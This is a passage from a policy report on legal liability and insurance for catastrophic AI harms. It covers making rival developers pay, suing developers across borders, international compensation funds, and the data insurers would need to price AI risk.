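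Friedman's main safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He would consider exceptions, for instance if the company was close to a major safety breakthrough, but every developer would claim to be close to one. Friedman also accepts that rivals have little to fear if courts seldom hold the responsible company liable. His proposal therefore depends on the same disputed rules about negligence, causation and strict liability as an ordinary lawsuit.

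### Victims and developers in different countries

A pandemic or a runaway computer worm would spread across borders. Foreign victims could sue at home, but if the developer had no assets there, they would have to persuade a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. They could also try suing in the developer's country. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American court sent the claims against Union Carbide back to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989.

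*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a smaller problem that is already plausible. A Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Local patients can sue the company that sold it, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is responsible. Courts in the two countries may apply different laws and award very different sums, and the local company may have no insurance.

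Americans would face the reverse problem with a Chinese model that anyone can download, because its developer might have no office, customers or bank account in the United States. The United States could instead require proof of insurance from American companies that host the model or sell access to it, much as it requires operators of large foreign tankers to show that they can pay for an oil spill before the ships enter its ports. This requirement would not cover people who download the model and run it privately.

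An international fund could pay victims without waiting for courts to settle who was responsible. Tran considers nuclear treaties and vaccine compensation as models. The United States belongs to a nuclear convention that, after an American accident, would add at most about $57 million to the $16 billion available domestically. Tran also questions why taxpayers should underwrite private AI companies, whose public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a large fund unlikely, and a fund without China would leave out the developers that American courts find hardest to reach.

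### What insurers need to know

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They can still insure a rare danger if they understand how it would happen. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures during Covid. After 2001 they built models of terrorism, which helped them price it better despite being very uncertain.

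AI researchers could supply some of the missing information.

| What insurers lack | How they would use it | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per million uses | Estimating how often claims will arise | Developers and incident researchers |
| How many businesses rely on the same model | Estimating how many claims could arrive together | Cloud companies and economists |
| How well safeguards work against persistent attackers | Setting discounts and conditions | Security researchers |
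| The likely damage from a successful attack | Setting the amount of cover | Biologists, engineers and disaster modellers |
| Whether test results predict later incidents | Deciding which evaluations to trust | Evaluation researchers with access to insurers' claims |

The last row would require researchers and insurers to work together. Researchers have test results and insurers will gradually collect claims data, but neither group can connect the two alone.

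Waiting for enough claims could take a long time. Trout notes that the cyber insurance market is still considered immature, although the first policies date back several decades. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market. A shared incident database could also help by collecting near misses as well as claims. Companies will hesitate to report anything that a plaintiff could use against them, a problem that aviation's voluntary reporting system addresses partly by removing names. An AI database could do the same, while developers keep the original logs, which a court could still demand.
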